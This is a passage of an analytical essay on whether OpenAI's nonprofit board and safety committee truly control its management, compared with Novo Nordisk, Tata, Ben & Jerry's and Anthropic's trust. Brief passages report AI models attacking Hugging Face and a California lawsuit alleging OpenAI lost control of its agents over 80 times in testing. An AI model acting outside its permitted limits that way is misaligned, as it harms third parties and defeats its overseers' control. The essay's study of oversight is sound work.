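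OpenAI has had private disagreements of its own. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, Shivon Zilis testified about the directors' concern over it. Field and Lopatto (2026) report that Zilis had also worried about a possible deal with Helion, which seemed to her to come up unexpectedly.

Not all of these disagreements are evidence of a strong board. The Israeli directors got the departure they wanted. OpenAI's directors complained only after ChatGPT was out, so their complaints show that they disagreed with management, but not that they could have stopped the release. An outsider who learns of a private dispute still has to find out how it ended.

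### Kolter's "no pushback"

For OpenAI, the best available evidence is Zico Kolter's testimony that the safety committee formally requested two delays and met no pushback.

Managers who take the committee seriously could have produced this result. They might have misjudged how much testing the committee wanted, accepted the delay and planned better next time. If so, formal requests should have become rarer as management learned what the committee expected. Kolter didn't give dates for the two requests, so outsiders can't check whether they did.

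A weak committee could also avoid pushback by choosing its requests carefully. Suppose its members had serious doubts about six models but asked for a delay only in the two cases where they expected management to agree. Kolter's testimony would still be accurate. To rule this out, an outsider would need to know whether the committee had held back objections.

The two sides may also have agreed. Lopatto and Field (2026) report from the trial that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, in teams that Kolter described to the court. These employees have probably found many of a model's problems before it reaches the committee. Managers might welcome a delay that their own experts also wanted. It would matter whether those experts were following their own judgment or preparing for the committee's questions.

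Kolter was testifying under oath, so a bitter private fight over the two requests is unlikely. His testimony doesn't rule out arguments that took place before the committee made a formal request, or arguments about matters on which it never made one.

Two formal requests would be a lot by the standards of the Israeli boards. In the earlier example, the committee reviewed 20 major releases. At the Israeli boards' refusal rate of 2.5%, 20 independent decisions would have only about a 9% chance of producing two or more refusals, and about a 60% chance of producing none. So the committee was probably more active than an ordinary board, if 20 is roughly right. The comparison favors OpenAI, because the Israeli figure counts decisions that went against management's proposals, and Kolter's requests may not have opposed management. A committee devoted to safety should also object to releases more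 often than an ordinary board objects to routine business.

### What would separate a strong board from a weak one

The most useful evidence would be a change in management's proposals after a change in the board. If managers are anticipating the directors' reactions, their plans should become more cautious when stricter directors join and less cautious when those directors leave. If they are ignoring the board, changes in its membership shouldn't affect their plans.

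Christiano's appointment to the nonprofit's board in September 2026 offers a chance to check this. Suppose management's release plans included two weeks of alignment testing before September and five weeks for similar models afterward. That would be consistent with management expecting tougher questions. But OpenAI was also responding to its models' attack on Hugging Face that summer, and Katzmann's objection about the FTC applies here too. The attack alone could explain longer cybersecurity tests. A new kind of test that Christiano had asked for, on a subject unrelated to the attack, would be better evidence of the board's influence.

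A change in the board's stated limits could be even more informative, because the membership would stay the same. Suppose the safety committee told management it would require 30 days of testing, and the plans went from 10 days to 30. Suppose it later reduced the requirement to 20 days, and the plans went to 20. Managers who wanted long tests anyway would have had no reason to shorten them. If the plans instead stayed at 10 days and the committee kept approving them, the limit did not constrain management.

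In *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann studied stated limits of this kind in politics by testing whether veto threats mattered in 443 cases of bargaining between presidents and Congress from 1946 to 1992. A researcher with access to OpenAI's records could run a similar test on a small scale by comparing drafts of release plans from before and after the committee gave a warning.

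It also matters how both sides behave when a lot of money is at stake. Managers can easily accept a 30-day limit when nobody is waiting for the model, but they will be more tempted to ignore it if a competitor has just released a better one and customers are leaving. If management still proposes 30 days, it probably expects the board to hold firm or shares the board's view of the risk. If management proposes 10 days and the directors drop their limit, they have shown that the limit applied only when keeping it cost the company little.

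The higher veto rate for important laws suggests that even a strong overseer will have some disputes over major decisions. A long period without visible disputes is therefore more suspicious when the decisions were important and the board and the company are known to have wanted different things, but it is hardly evidence at all when the decisions were routine product updates.

Researchers could count the decisions that went ahead despite a board's opposition, as well as its vetoes. Cameron and McCarty predict that a president's veto power reduces the number of bills that become law despite his opposition. They suggest using this prediction to test a historical claim that early presidents felt they should veto bills only to protect the Constitution. If the claim is true, more bills that presidents opposed should have become law before the custom broke down than after. At OpenAI, researchers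 could count the releases that went ahead although most of the safety committee's members thought they shouldn't. If the committee has real control, there should be few such releases, whether or not it has ever formally halted one.

### Whether anything could disprove control

An obvious objection is that if a veto shows that the board has control, and the absence of vetoes shows that management is afraid of the board, then no evidence could count against control. The American Institute for Economic Research has published a strong version of the argument from fear, applied to Congress, which "never has to use those weapons" because the threat is enough. Anyone could make the same argument about a board that had never done anything.

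The objection applies to people who treat the absence of visible conflict as proof of board control, but not to those who claim control and specify what evidence would change their minds. Weingast and Moran did this for Congress. If the FTC's cases had not followed the subcommittee's preferences, their theory would have failed the test. Critics could still dispute the evidence by challenging the measurements, as Chassy did.

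Defenders of OpenAI's structure could also commit to what evidence would change their minds. For example, they could agree that the board's control over releases is nominal if the directors repeatedly approve plans that break limits they set themselves, or if management releases a model after the safety committee has told it to stop. Skeptics could agree to change their minds if management adjusted its plans to match whenever the committee tightened or relaxed its limits.

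To apply these tests fairly, an outsider has to establish what the directors wanted without inferring it from how they voted. Otherwise, a defender can explain any lax decision by saying the directors must have wanted it. Weingast and Moran used ratings of senators' earlier votes, which were imperfect but didn't depend on what the FTC did. No such ratings exist for OpenAI's directors. Christiano and Kolter have published research on AI safety that gives some idea of their views, but the views of some of the business executives on the board about testing are harder to find out.

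Most of the evidence that could settle the question is inside OpenAI, so for now only the company and its nonprofit can test whether managers anticipate the board's objections.

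## Other companies where a foundation's or trust's power was tested

Outsiders can't read OpenAI's board papers, but they can look at companies where a similar arrangement was tested. At the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the Indian conglomerate Tata, charitable bodies with most of the votes replaced the people in charge. At the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, an independent board whose rights came from a contract lost most of its seats in a dispute with the brand's owner. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, has a trust that can appoint most of its directors, but the trust's power has not yet been publicly tested.

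The first three cases help identify which signs would have let an observer judge correctly, a year earlier, whether the board had real power. We know about these cases because a dispute became public, so we can't use them to estimate how often a board with no public dispute has real power.

### Novo Nordisk

Novo Nordisk makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which funds medical research and other causes, controls it through an investment company, Novo Holdings. In May 2025 the foundation had 77% of the votes with only 28% of the share capital, because Novo Holdings owns all the preferred shares, which carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. According to Novo Holdings' *The Novo Group*, the foundation is also obliged to keep control.

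In October 2024, an observer would have seen little sign of the foundation using this power. Novo Nordisk reported that its annual meeting that year had left Helge Lund as chair of the company's board and Henrik Poulsen as vice chair. Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen had been chief executive since 2017, and the company had grown enormously. If the observer had started with a 50% estimate that the foundation had real control, and had applied the earlier invented likelihood ratio of about 0.9 to each of ten quiet years, the estimate would have fallen to roughly 25%.

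In May 2025, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that Jørgensen would step down by "mutual agreement" with the board. The company also disclosed that the foundation's board had started the discussion about replacing him sooner and wanted more representation on the company's board. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, began attending the company's board meetings as an observer.

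That summer, the company's board and the foundation said they were aligned on Novo Nordisk's future. Sørensen later said they had agreed only about the candidates, according to BioSpace's *Novo Foundation replaces pharma's board, revealing deep divisions over leadership*. They had at first disagreed about whether to replace Jørgensen at all. By October they also disagreed about the board itself. The directors wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted a larger change sooner.

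On 21 October, Novo Nordisk (2025) called a special shareholders' meeting, and Lund, Poulsen and five other directors announced that they would not stand for election. Lund said the board had taken into account the foundation's "control of the majority of votes". This is unusually clear evidence of directors giving way because they expected to be outvoted. They left before the foundation had to outvote them, so a count of contested votes would have missed this case.

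Shareholders elected Sørensen as chair on 14 November, along with three other new directors. Novo Nordisk (2026) reported that shareholders re-elected all four in March 2026.

The Novo Nordisk dispute meets most of the conditions for a good override. Both sides described the disagreement, the foundation caused the outcome, and the outcome held. But the foundation mainly overrode the company's board, not its management. It supported the new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, and his plans for the company (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025). The departure of his predecessor, Jørgensen, is better evidence of power over management, although the company presented it as a joint decision and Jørgensen may have been willing to go.

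### Tata

Tata Sons is the holding company of the Tata group, whose businesses include steel, cars and software. Two charitable trusts hold 65.89% of its shares, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Tata Consultancy Services Limited v. Cyrus Investments Pvt. Ltd. and Ors* (2021). The largest other shareholder, with 18.37%, is the Shapoorji Pallonji Group. It is the family business of Cyrus Mistry, who became executive chairman of Tata Sons in December 2012. The company's articles of association give certain directors an "affirmative vote", which means some decisions need their support.

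By October 2015, Cyrus Mistry had been chairman of Tata Sons for almost three years, and the Tata trusts had made no public attempt to remove him. On 24 October 2016, the board replaced him with his predecessor, Ratan Tata, who also chaired the trusts. Shareholders removed Mistry from the board in February 2017.

Two of the Mistry family's companies then went to court, complaining that the directors had become "mere puppets" of Ratan Tata and the trustees. They were alleging misconduct, but their complaint, if accurate, also described very strong control. A tribunal dismissed the case in 2018. In December 2019 an appeal tribunal declared Mistry's removal illegal and ordered his reinstatement. The Supreme Court set that order aside in March 2021 (Gaur, 2021, *Chronicles of Tata-Mistry*). By then N. Chandrasekaran had been running the group for four years, so the trusts' choice had lasted.

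The trusts' power to decide who leads Tata Sons looks less certain after events in 2026 than it did in 2021. The trustees had unanimously resolved in July 2025 that Chandrasekaran should have another five-year term. But Noel Tata, who now chairs the trusts and sits on the Tata Sons board, raised concerns at a board meeting in February 2026, and the board put off the decision. Rediff's *Tata Sons Delays Chandrasekaran's Extension Amid Internal Concerns* (2026) reports that Noel Tata was understood to want assurances that Tata Sons would not list its shares on the stock market.

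Chandrasekaran tried to win Noel Tata over. In May he called a special board meeting at which the heads of Air India, Tata Electronics and Tata Digital presented their businesses. According to Outlook Business' *Tata Sons at Crossroads*, no Tata Sons chairman had called such a meeting before to present a business review to the trusts' chairman. Noel Tata still thought it was too early to decide. In August, Chandrasekaran said he would not seek another term.

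One trust representative's objection had been enough to block Chandrasekaran's reappointment until 17 September, when the company's board asked him to reconsider and reappointed him by a majority vote. The company's statement, quoted in IANS's *Tata Sons confirms N Chandrasekaran's reappointment as Chairman for another 5 years* (2026), cited the trustees' own resolution from the previous year. The trusts disputed the decision within days. They argued that no deadlock had occurred to justify a casting vote, and that such a vote couldn't override the company's articles, according to The New Indian Express' *Tata Trusts challenges Chandrasekaran's reappointment, says casting vote cannot override AoA* (2026).

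If the reappointment stands, the trusts will have lost a dispute over the same post they controlled in 2016. They hold almost two-thirds of the shares, so they could ordinarily outvote all other shareholders, but only if the trustees agree. The trustees had already split in September 2025 over renominating Vijay Singh, one of the trusts' representatives on the Tata Sons board. Noel Tata and another trustee supported him, but the other four at the meeting voted him down. Outlook Business' *The Tata Power Struggle* links the split to accusations that the trusts' representatives had not passed on everything they learned at Tata Sons.

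### Ben & Jerry's

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement let the company keep an independent board with authority over its social mission. The board did not own the company, so its power depended on Unilever keeping its promises or a court enforcing them.

The first major conflict came in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee the next year, and the ice cream stayed on sale. In 2024 Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever, accusing it of silencing the brand's political statements. Unilever denied the accusation.

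An outsider in December 2024 would therefore have seen a board that openly defied its owner and was willing to sue. That visible conflict alone made the board look far more powerful than Novo Nordisk's foundation, but its failure to stop the sales in the occupied territories already made it look weak at enforcing its decisions.

The board's position weakened quickly after that. The brand's chief executive, David Stever, left in March 2025. The board alleged that Unilever had forced him out for supporting the board, while Unilever called his departure part of a wider restructuring, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026). In December, Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and set term limits that forced out two more directors by the end of the year. The board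 said these changes broke the merger agreement, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's board says Magnum's removal of chair, directors is unauthorized* (2025).

By late January 2026, six of Ben & Jerry's eight directors were gone (Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud*, 2026). The two who remained were the brand's chief executive, Jochanan Senf, and Michiel Kruyt, a Unilever appointee (CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben and Jerry's board*, 2026). Magnum had alleged serious misconduct by Mittal. In March she sued Unilever for defamation, accusing it of campaigning to drive her off the board (Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry’s Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation*, 2026).

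The courts have given the former directors only limited help. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a nonprofit that the brand funds, won permission to join the main lawsuit in March. But on 21 August 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and narrowed another (Mishra, 2026, *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit*). He ruled that under the merger agreement, neither the directors nor the foundation could sue on the company's behalf, including over who sits on the board. The directors could still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue over missed payments on their own behalf, according to Euronext's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*.

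The ruling was mostly about who could sue over which issues. It did not decide whether Magnum was entitled to force the directors out under the new rules, and the directors could still win on that point. But by the time of the ruling they had been off the board for about eight months, so they couldn't use their rights in time to affect the decisions that mattered.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

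Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T stock, a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some directors. The trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust's power to elect directors was to grow in stages as time passed and the company raised more money.

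Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026. Under its prospectus, the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, Stokel-Walker reports. Four directors would ordinarily be enough to dismiss a chief executive. The founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

The trust's power over model releases is less direct than that of OpenAI's safety committee, which has an explicit right to halt them. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to Anthropic's board on such questions. If there is none, trustees who opposed a release would have to rely on the directors they had chosen, and replace them if they didn't act.

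The trustees have used their right to appoint Anthropic directors, including Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, praised him warmly when the company announced his appointment. The trust also chooses its own members, and Anthropic announced that it recently added Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. These decisions show that the appointment process works, but not that the trustees could impose a director whom management opposed.

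No dispute between the trustees and management appears to have become public. This is even weaker evidence about the trust's power than it would be at OpenAI, because the trust's voting power grew in stages, and a lack of conflict before it could choose a majority of the directors is little guide to what it could do now. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, who may therefore share the founders' commitment to the mission or be slow to challenge them.

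### Which signs pointed the right way

The table shows what an observer could have known about each finished or continuing dispute roughly a year before it reached a crisis.

| Case | Formal power | Visible record by then | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk, October 2024 | Most of the votes | Quiet | The foundation prevailed |
| Tata, October 2015 | Most of the shares | Quiet | The trusts prevailed |
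| Tata, September 2025 | Most of the shares | A lasting override in 2016 | Disputed reappointment |
| Ben & Jerry's, December 2024 | A contract with the owner | Open conflict and a lawsuit | Most directors lost their seats |

Voting power was a better guide to who won than how visible the conflict was. The quiet bodies had the votes to replace directors and won, while the one that fought in public lacked those votes and lost. This supports the accounting rules' focus on what a holder could do with its rights, but four disputes are too few to establish a pattern. Tata's second dispute also suggests that formal power and a past victory may not be enough when the controlling body is divided.

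### What carries over to OpenAI

Like the bodies that won, OpenAI's nonprofit can replace the company's directors by its own vote, without first persuading a court or other shareholders. Its Class N stock gives it this power. Magnum emptied Ben & Jerry's independent board by changing the rules for serving on it. OpenAI's company couldn't do the same to the nonprofit, because the nonprofit's board chooses its own members.

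The safety committee's contractual rights are closer to those of Ben & Jerry's board. If the company ignored an order to halt a release, the nonprofit might have to enforce the contract or replace the company's directors, and the company could release the model before the nonprofit finished doing either. The nonprofit is still better placed than Ben & Jerry's directors were, because it has its own contract with the company and California's attorney general can go to court over the restructuring agreements.

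The overlap between OpenAI's boards weakens the comparison with Novo Nordisk. The Danish dispute became visible because two largely separate groups disagreed. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Novo Group Governance Principles* normally bar anyone from sitting on both the foundation's board and the drugmaker's, and require the drugmaker to have an independent chair. The foundation's board temporarily exempted Sørensen from both rules, reasoning in *Novo Group Governance Principles Temporary Exceptions* that the need for experienced leadership outweighed the need for distance.

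Sørensen now chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, as Bret Taylor does at OpenAI. Sørensen intends to stay for only two or three years and told investors that the foundation didn't want to govern this way in the long run. While he holds both posts, outsiders will find it harder to tell when the two disagree. OpenAI's boards overlap far more, so they are very unlikely to announce publicly that they have failed to agree.

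Noel Tata, who is both a trustee and a director of Tata Sons, held up a reappointment that the trustees had unanimously supported. A person with direct knowledge of the matter told Rediff that he was acting as a director of Tata Sons and not necessarily against the trustees. OpenAI's shared directors could also reach one conclusion as directors of the nonprofit and another as directors of a company with investors. An outsider would need to know which role they were acting in, and whether anyone held them to the nonprofit board's decision.

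Staff matter much more at OpenAI than they did at Novo Nordisk. Novo Nordisk was cutting jobs when the foundation intervened, and its workforce fell from about 78,400 in August 2025 to about 68,800 by the following March. Its employees could hardly threaten to leave together, and the company would still have had its factories and patents if they had left. The foundation also supported the chief executive. Neither the Novo Nordisk case nor the Tata case shows that voting power can survive a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI in November 2023.

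What the dispute is about also matters. Novo Nordisk's foundation thought the board had reacted too slowly to changes in the American market. The company's shares had fallen 36% that year, and analysts at the bank BMO thought investors might welcome new directors. The foundation and the other shareholders therefore had much the same interest in replacing the board. Ben & Jerry's directors were fighting for a social mission that their owner thought was bad for business, and they lost, although they also lacked voting control.

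OpenAI's nonprofit has the voting control that Ben & Jerry's board lacked, but if it halted a profitable release for safety reasons, it would be acting against both investors' financial interests and management's wishes. None of these companies has tested that combination. Investors who supported a foundation's demand for better results might side with management against a demand to give up revenue, and at OpenAI they could offer the staff jobs elsewhere, as Microsoft did in 2023.

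## Records that could show control without a public dispute

Minutes, drafts and contracts can show what OpenAI's directors wanted and whether they got it, even if they never argued in public. But outsiders can read very few of these documents. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies don't have to make much public.

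The table lists the most useful records and what each would have to show.

| Record | Who has it | Public? | Sign of real control | Sign of nominal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board and committee minutes | The nonprofit and the company | No | Directors rejected a plan that management defended | Directors objected, then approved the plan unchanged |
| First and final release plans | The company | No | Longer testing after the safety committee asked for it | No change after the committee objected |
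| Written consent of September 2024 | The nonprofit | Only a short passage | The committee can give orders | The committee can only advise |
| Approval-rights contract | Both, and California's attorney general | No | No release without the committee's approval | The company can release a model during a dispute |
| Support and services agreement | Both | No | Company staff who work for the committee | No way to enforce the committee's requests |
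| Recusal records | The company | No | Directors changed a deal in Altman's absence | Altman shaped the deal and missed only the vote |
| Tax filings | The nonprofit and the tax authorities | Yes | Spending on oversight | Spending only on grants and administration |
| Share-offering documents | The company and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Not yet | The nonprofit's powers survive a listing | Its powers weaken or lapse |
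| Notes of meetings with the attorneys general | Their offices and OpenAI | No | Directors describe disputes they won | Directors can't answer questions about safety |
| Annual mission report | The company | Apparently not published yet | Disputed decisions, with dates and outcomes | No action by the committee in a year of serious incidents |

### Minutes and release plans

Minutes can record objections even when the vote was unanimous, as they did at the Israeli companies. But lawyers often edit them with a future lawsuit in mind. A line such as "the committee discussed the release and approved it" could describe a strong committee or a weak one. The papers sent out before the meeting may be more useful. If the safety committee received 300 pages of test results the night before a vote, it probably relied on management's summary.

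The absence of a written objection in the files doesn't prove that nobody objected. Ilya Sutskever, for example, sent his memo about Altman to the outside directors as a disappearing email.

Release plans are most informative alongside the recommendation from OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group. Suppose the advisory group recommended releasing a model on 1 March, management planned for that date, and the final plan, written after the safety committee met, moved the release to 1 April. If the minutes show that the committee asked for more tests and management argued against them, the committee probably caused the delay. If the advisory group had instead recommended 1 April, the committee may have added nothing. The two models that Zico Kolter testified about would be good first cases to examine.

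### The contracts between the nonprofit and the company

The California Attorney General's memorandum quotes one passage of the written consent that defines the safety committee's authority. The passage mentions "overseeing and reviewing" safety practices, but not a right to stop anything. The rest of the consent, which outsiders haven't seen, may contain that right. If it doesn't, the committee's power to halt releases depends on OpenAI's practice and its promises to the two states.

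California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, should already have the contract that gives the committee its approval right, because the memorandum requires OpenAI to promptly send his office a copy and any material amendments. It also says the right should be consistent with OpenAI's practice before the recapitalization, so release records from before October 2025 could help show what "approval" meant.

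The contract would be more useful if it covered what happens when the company ignores the committee. The committee would be stronger if it could go straight to court for an emergency order, and much weaker if the company could cancel the contract at short notice. But even a strong contract wouldn't show that the directors were willing to use it.

The company owes the nonprofit free help under a support and services agreement, which it can't end without the nonprofit's written consent. But under the memorandum, any access to advanced research must preserve the value of OpenAI's intellectual property. That might give management a reason to refuse if, for example, the committee wants an outside laboratory to examine an unreleased model. The memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to send this agreement to the attorney general. A record of what the committee requested, what it received and how long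 that took would be better evidence than the agreement itself.

### Recusal and independence

Recusal records would help show whether the board controlled deals such as the Cerebras contract. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition critical of OpenAI, asked Bonta to investigate the contract. The records should show when Altman and Adam D'Angelo left the discussion, who negotiated in their place and whether the terms changed.

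OpenAI also hasn't published how the company's board judges its members' independence. Not For Private Gain counts six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including D'Angelo, whose company Quora runs a chatbot platform that is a major OpenAI customer, and Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion data center fund. All six sit on the company's nine-member board. If those ties disqualified them, only three directors would be independent, two short of the majority the restructuring agreements require.

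### Tax filings and share-offering documents

American charities file a public tax return, Form 990, every year. It lists grants, senior employees' pay and the highest-paid outside contractors, so it could show that the nonprofit had hired its own safety experts or law firm. Charities also report on the form whether their board and its committees kept minutes, but not what the minutes contain. With extensions, a charity may not file its 2026 return until November 2027.

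The form has already caused one argument about OpenAI's mission. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed the mission statement on its returns six times in nine filings, and that the latest version no longer mentioned safety. These changes are weak evidence about control, because the directors must follow the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not the one on the form. Not For Private Gain found no public change to the certificate's mission since the restructuring.

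The share offering could reveal much more. A company that files confidentially, as OpenAI has, must publish its registration statement at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. It normally has to attach its charter and important contracts, although it can black out some details. The attached contracts could include the two unpublished ones with the nonprofit. The company would also have to describe large deals in which its directors or executives have an interest.

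*We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026), by two members of EyesOnOpenAI, calls on the SEC to look closely at the offering. Not For Private Gain wants the nonprofit to publish its written approval if the offering involves any of the six changes that need its consent. Approval with conditions that management had resisted would be good evidence of control.

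A prospectus may still not show who controls the company. Stokel-Walker found that Anthropic's doesn't make clear who has the final say over releases. OpenAI's will probably warn investors that the nonprofit could delay products for safety reasons. Lawyers include such warnings for risks that may never occur, so a generic one would be weak evidence of control. A statement that the committee had delayed a particular model, with the amount of revenue lost, would be much stronger evidence.

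After a listing, OpenAI would also have to report certain events within four business days. If a company director resigned over a disagreement about how the business was run, OpenAI would have to describe the disagreement. This requirement wouldn't cover Kolter or Paul Christiano, who sit only on the nonprofit's board.

### The annual report on the mission

OpenAI is required to report annually on its mission. The first report had not appeared by early September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published it by early December, more than five weeks after the first anniversary of the recapitalization. There is therefore no official account yet of how often the safety committee has intervened.

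The memorandum sets no exact date, so OpenAI could argue that a report by the end of the year is on time. Its lawyers may also want it to say little before a share offering and during a lawsuit. The delay is weak evidence against real control, because the nonprofit's directors could have insisted on a report but may have agreed to wait.

The memorandum doesn't say what the report must contain beyond demonstrating progress. Not For Private Gain asked for eight disclosures:

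- what counts as a "safety or security" decision;
- when and how the safety committee has used its authority, including any role before the Hugging Face incident and in the Pentagon contract;
- the money, staff and technology that the committee receives, in numbers;
- how the company told the committee about safety incidents, and what the committee did;
- how directors who sit on both boards handle conflicts, and whether the nonprofit has its own lawyers;
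- how OpenAI would keep its promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first;
- whether the nonprofit's powers would survive a share offering;
- which company directors count as independent, and why.

The disclosures about the committee's actions and the incidents would be most useful for judging control, especially if the report included cases where management had objected.

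### What outside reviewers found

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review rated OpenAI on 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements. Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology wrote it with Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail of Encode.

| Rating | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; the nonprofit's Class N powers; an unchanged mission; publication of OpenAI's charter of principles; the safety committee's power to halt releases |
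| Presumed compliant | 8 | Directors' duties to the mission; charitable assets in California; the six written approvals; the committee's approval right; its chair's observer rights; meetings with the attorneys general; 21 days' notice of major changes; training for shared directors |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission in safety decisions; resources for the nonprofit; an independent majority on the company's board |
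| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and committees of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board; the annual report |

Christiano's appointment on 9 September has since settled the question of the second director.

"Presumed compliant" mostly means the reviewers saw no sign of a breach. They gave this rating to the committee's approval right even though OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the right still exists. Only one of the 20 ratings, on the power to halt releases, rests on evidence that the nonprofit used its authority over the company. The nonprofit could receive top ratings on most of the list even if it controlled the company in name only.

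The reviewers doubted that OpenAI considers only the mission in safety decisions, mainly because of the Hugging Face incident. But directors who consider only the mission can still misjudge a risk. Minutes showing that directors weighed lost revenue or a competitor's launch would be much stronger evidence of a breach.

The review also criticizes OpenAI for publishing a second, narrower safety policy in May 2026 to meet California and European rules. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million for each breach of that policy. The older Preparedness Framework makes stricter promises, such as halting development of a model that reaches a critical level of capability. If the state can enforce only the newer policy, it may be up to the safety committee to hold the company to the older one.

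These reviewers had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, so they are not neutral. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the final arrangement a substantial improvement on that plan but "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission. But the reviewers list their sources and give OpenAI credit, including for the committee's two formal requests to delay models.

In October the *OpenAI Report Card* was harsher, concluding that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It also criticizes OpenAI for closing safety teams. EyesOnOpenAI appears to have written the card, since it refers to the campaigners' own letter to Bonta in May. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition has more than 60 California civic groups and wants an independent charity to control OpenAI's nonprofit assets. The card argues that nobody could realistically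 have expected OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit. The campaigners are therefore unlikely to read ambiguous evidence in OpenAI's favor, which makes the facts in the card more useful than its grades.

When it completed the recapitalization, OpenAI called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". It also said its talks with the attorneys general had led to changes that made OpenAI better. The comparison with other companies may be fair, but it concerns only the company's structure, and OpenAI made it before the new arrangement had faced a serious test.

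### What California's attorney general can see

California's attorney general can learn more than most outsiders. OpenAI has to help his office set the agenda for their regular meetings and give it timely information about operations and the mission, but nothing about the meetings is public. The memorandum also doesn't specifically entitle him to meetings with the safety committee.

Bonta's office was investigating the Hugging Face incident by early September. On 30 September he said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026). In mid-November he sued the nonprofit and the company under California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of misleading the public and testing dangerous models without adequate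 safeguards.

The complaint suggests that the regular meetings haven't given the state everything it wants. The state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the state's allegations in a case where it is seeking penalties, and the count may include minor incidents.

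A list of those incidents would still be a good test of the safety committee's access to information. For each one, an outsider would want to know when staff discovered it, when the committee heard about it and what the committee ordered. It would be evidence of real control if directors learned of the serious incidents within days and made the company change its tests. Directors who learned of them from the news would have had little chance to exercise control.

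The lawsuit could bring some of these records into court, although a judge may keep them sealed. It could also divide the two defendants' interests, because the nonprofit might defend itself at the company's expense by showing that the company had kept its committee uninformed. In that case, it would matter a great deal whether the nonprofit has its own lawyers.

The Federal Trade Commission could also obtain records. On 14 October it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

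### How the sources can mislead

Trial witnesses testify under oath, so they have a strong reason not to invent facts. But they mostly answer the questions lawyers ask. The lawyers in Elon Musk's case were arguing about OpenAI's charitable purpose and had little reason to establish how long each delay lasted or whether management had resisted it.

A company report has a different problem, because the company chooses the examples. Suppose the committee and management had three serious disputes in a year, with independent outcomes, and the committee would win each with probability 0.80 under real control and 0.20 under nominal control. A win in a randomly chosen dispute would have a likelihood ratio of 4, which would raise a 50% estimate of real control to 80%. If the company instead looks for a win to publish, it will find at least one with probability 0.992 under real control and 0.488 under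 nominal control. The ratio is then only about 2, and the estimate rises to 67%. If the report covered all three disputes and the committee had won every one, the ratio would be 64.

Leaks tend to exaggerate conflict. An employee who lost an argument has more reason to call a journalist than one who won, and journalists rarely report on friendly meetings. OpenAI's staff have leaked a good deal about other subjects, so the lack of leaked fights between the safety committee and management is mild evidence that there were few, but it doesn't show which side was giving way.

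### The case for keeping minutes private

Directors may speak less freely if they expect the public to read their words. A director who worries about a model but isn't sure may keep quiet, or raise the matter in a phone call that leaves no record. Published minutes could also reveal security flaws that the company hasn't fixed.

In 1993 the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee agreed to publish full transcripts of its meetings with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then became less willing to disagree openly with the chairman. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat also found more conformity, but they found better preparation by less experienced members too. Their results suggested that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity.

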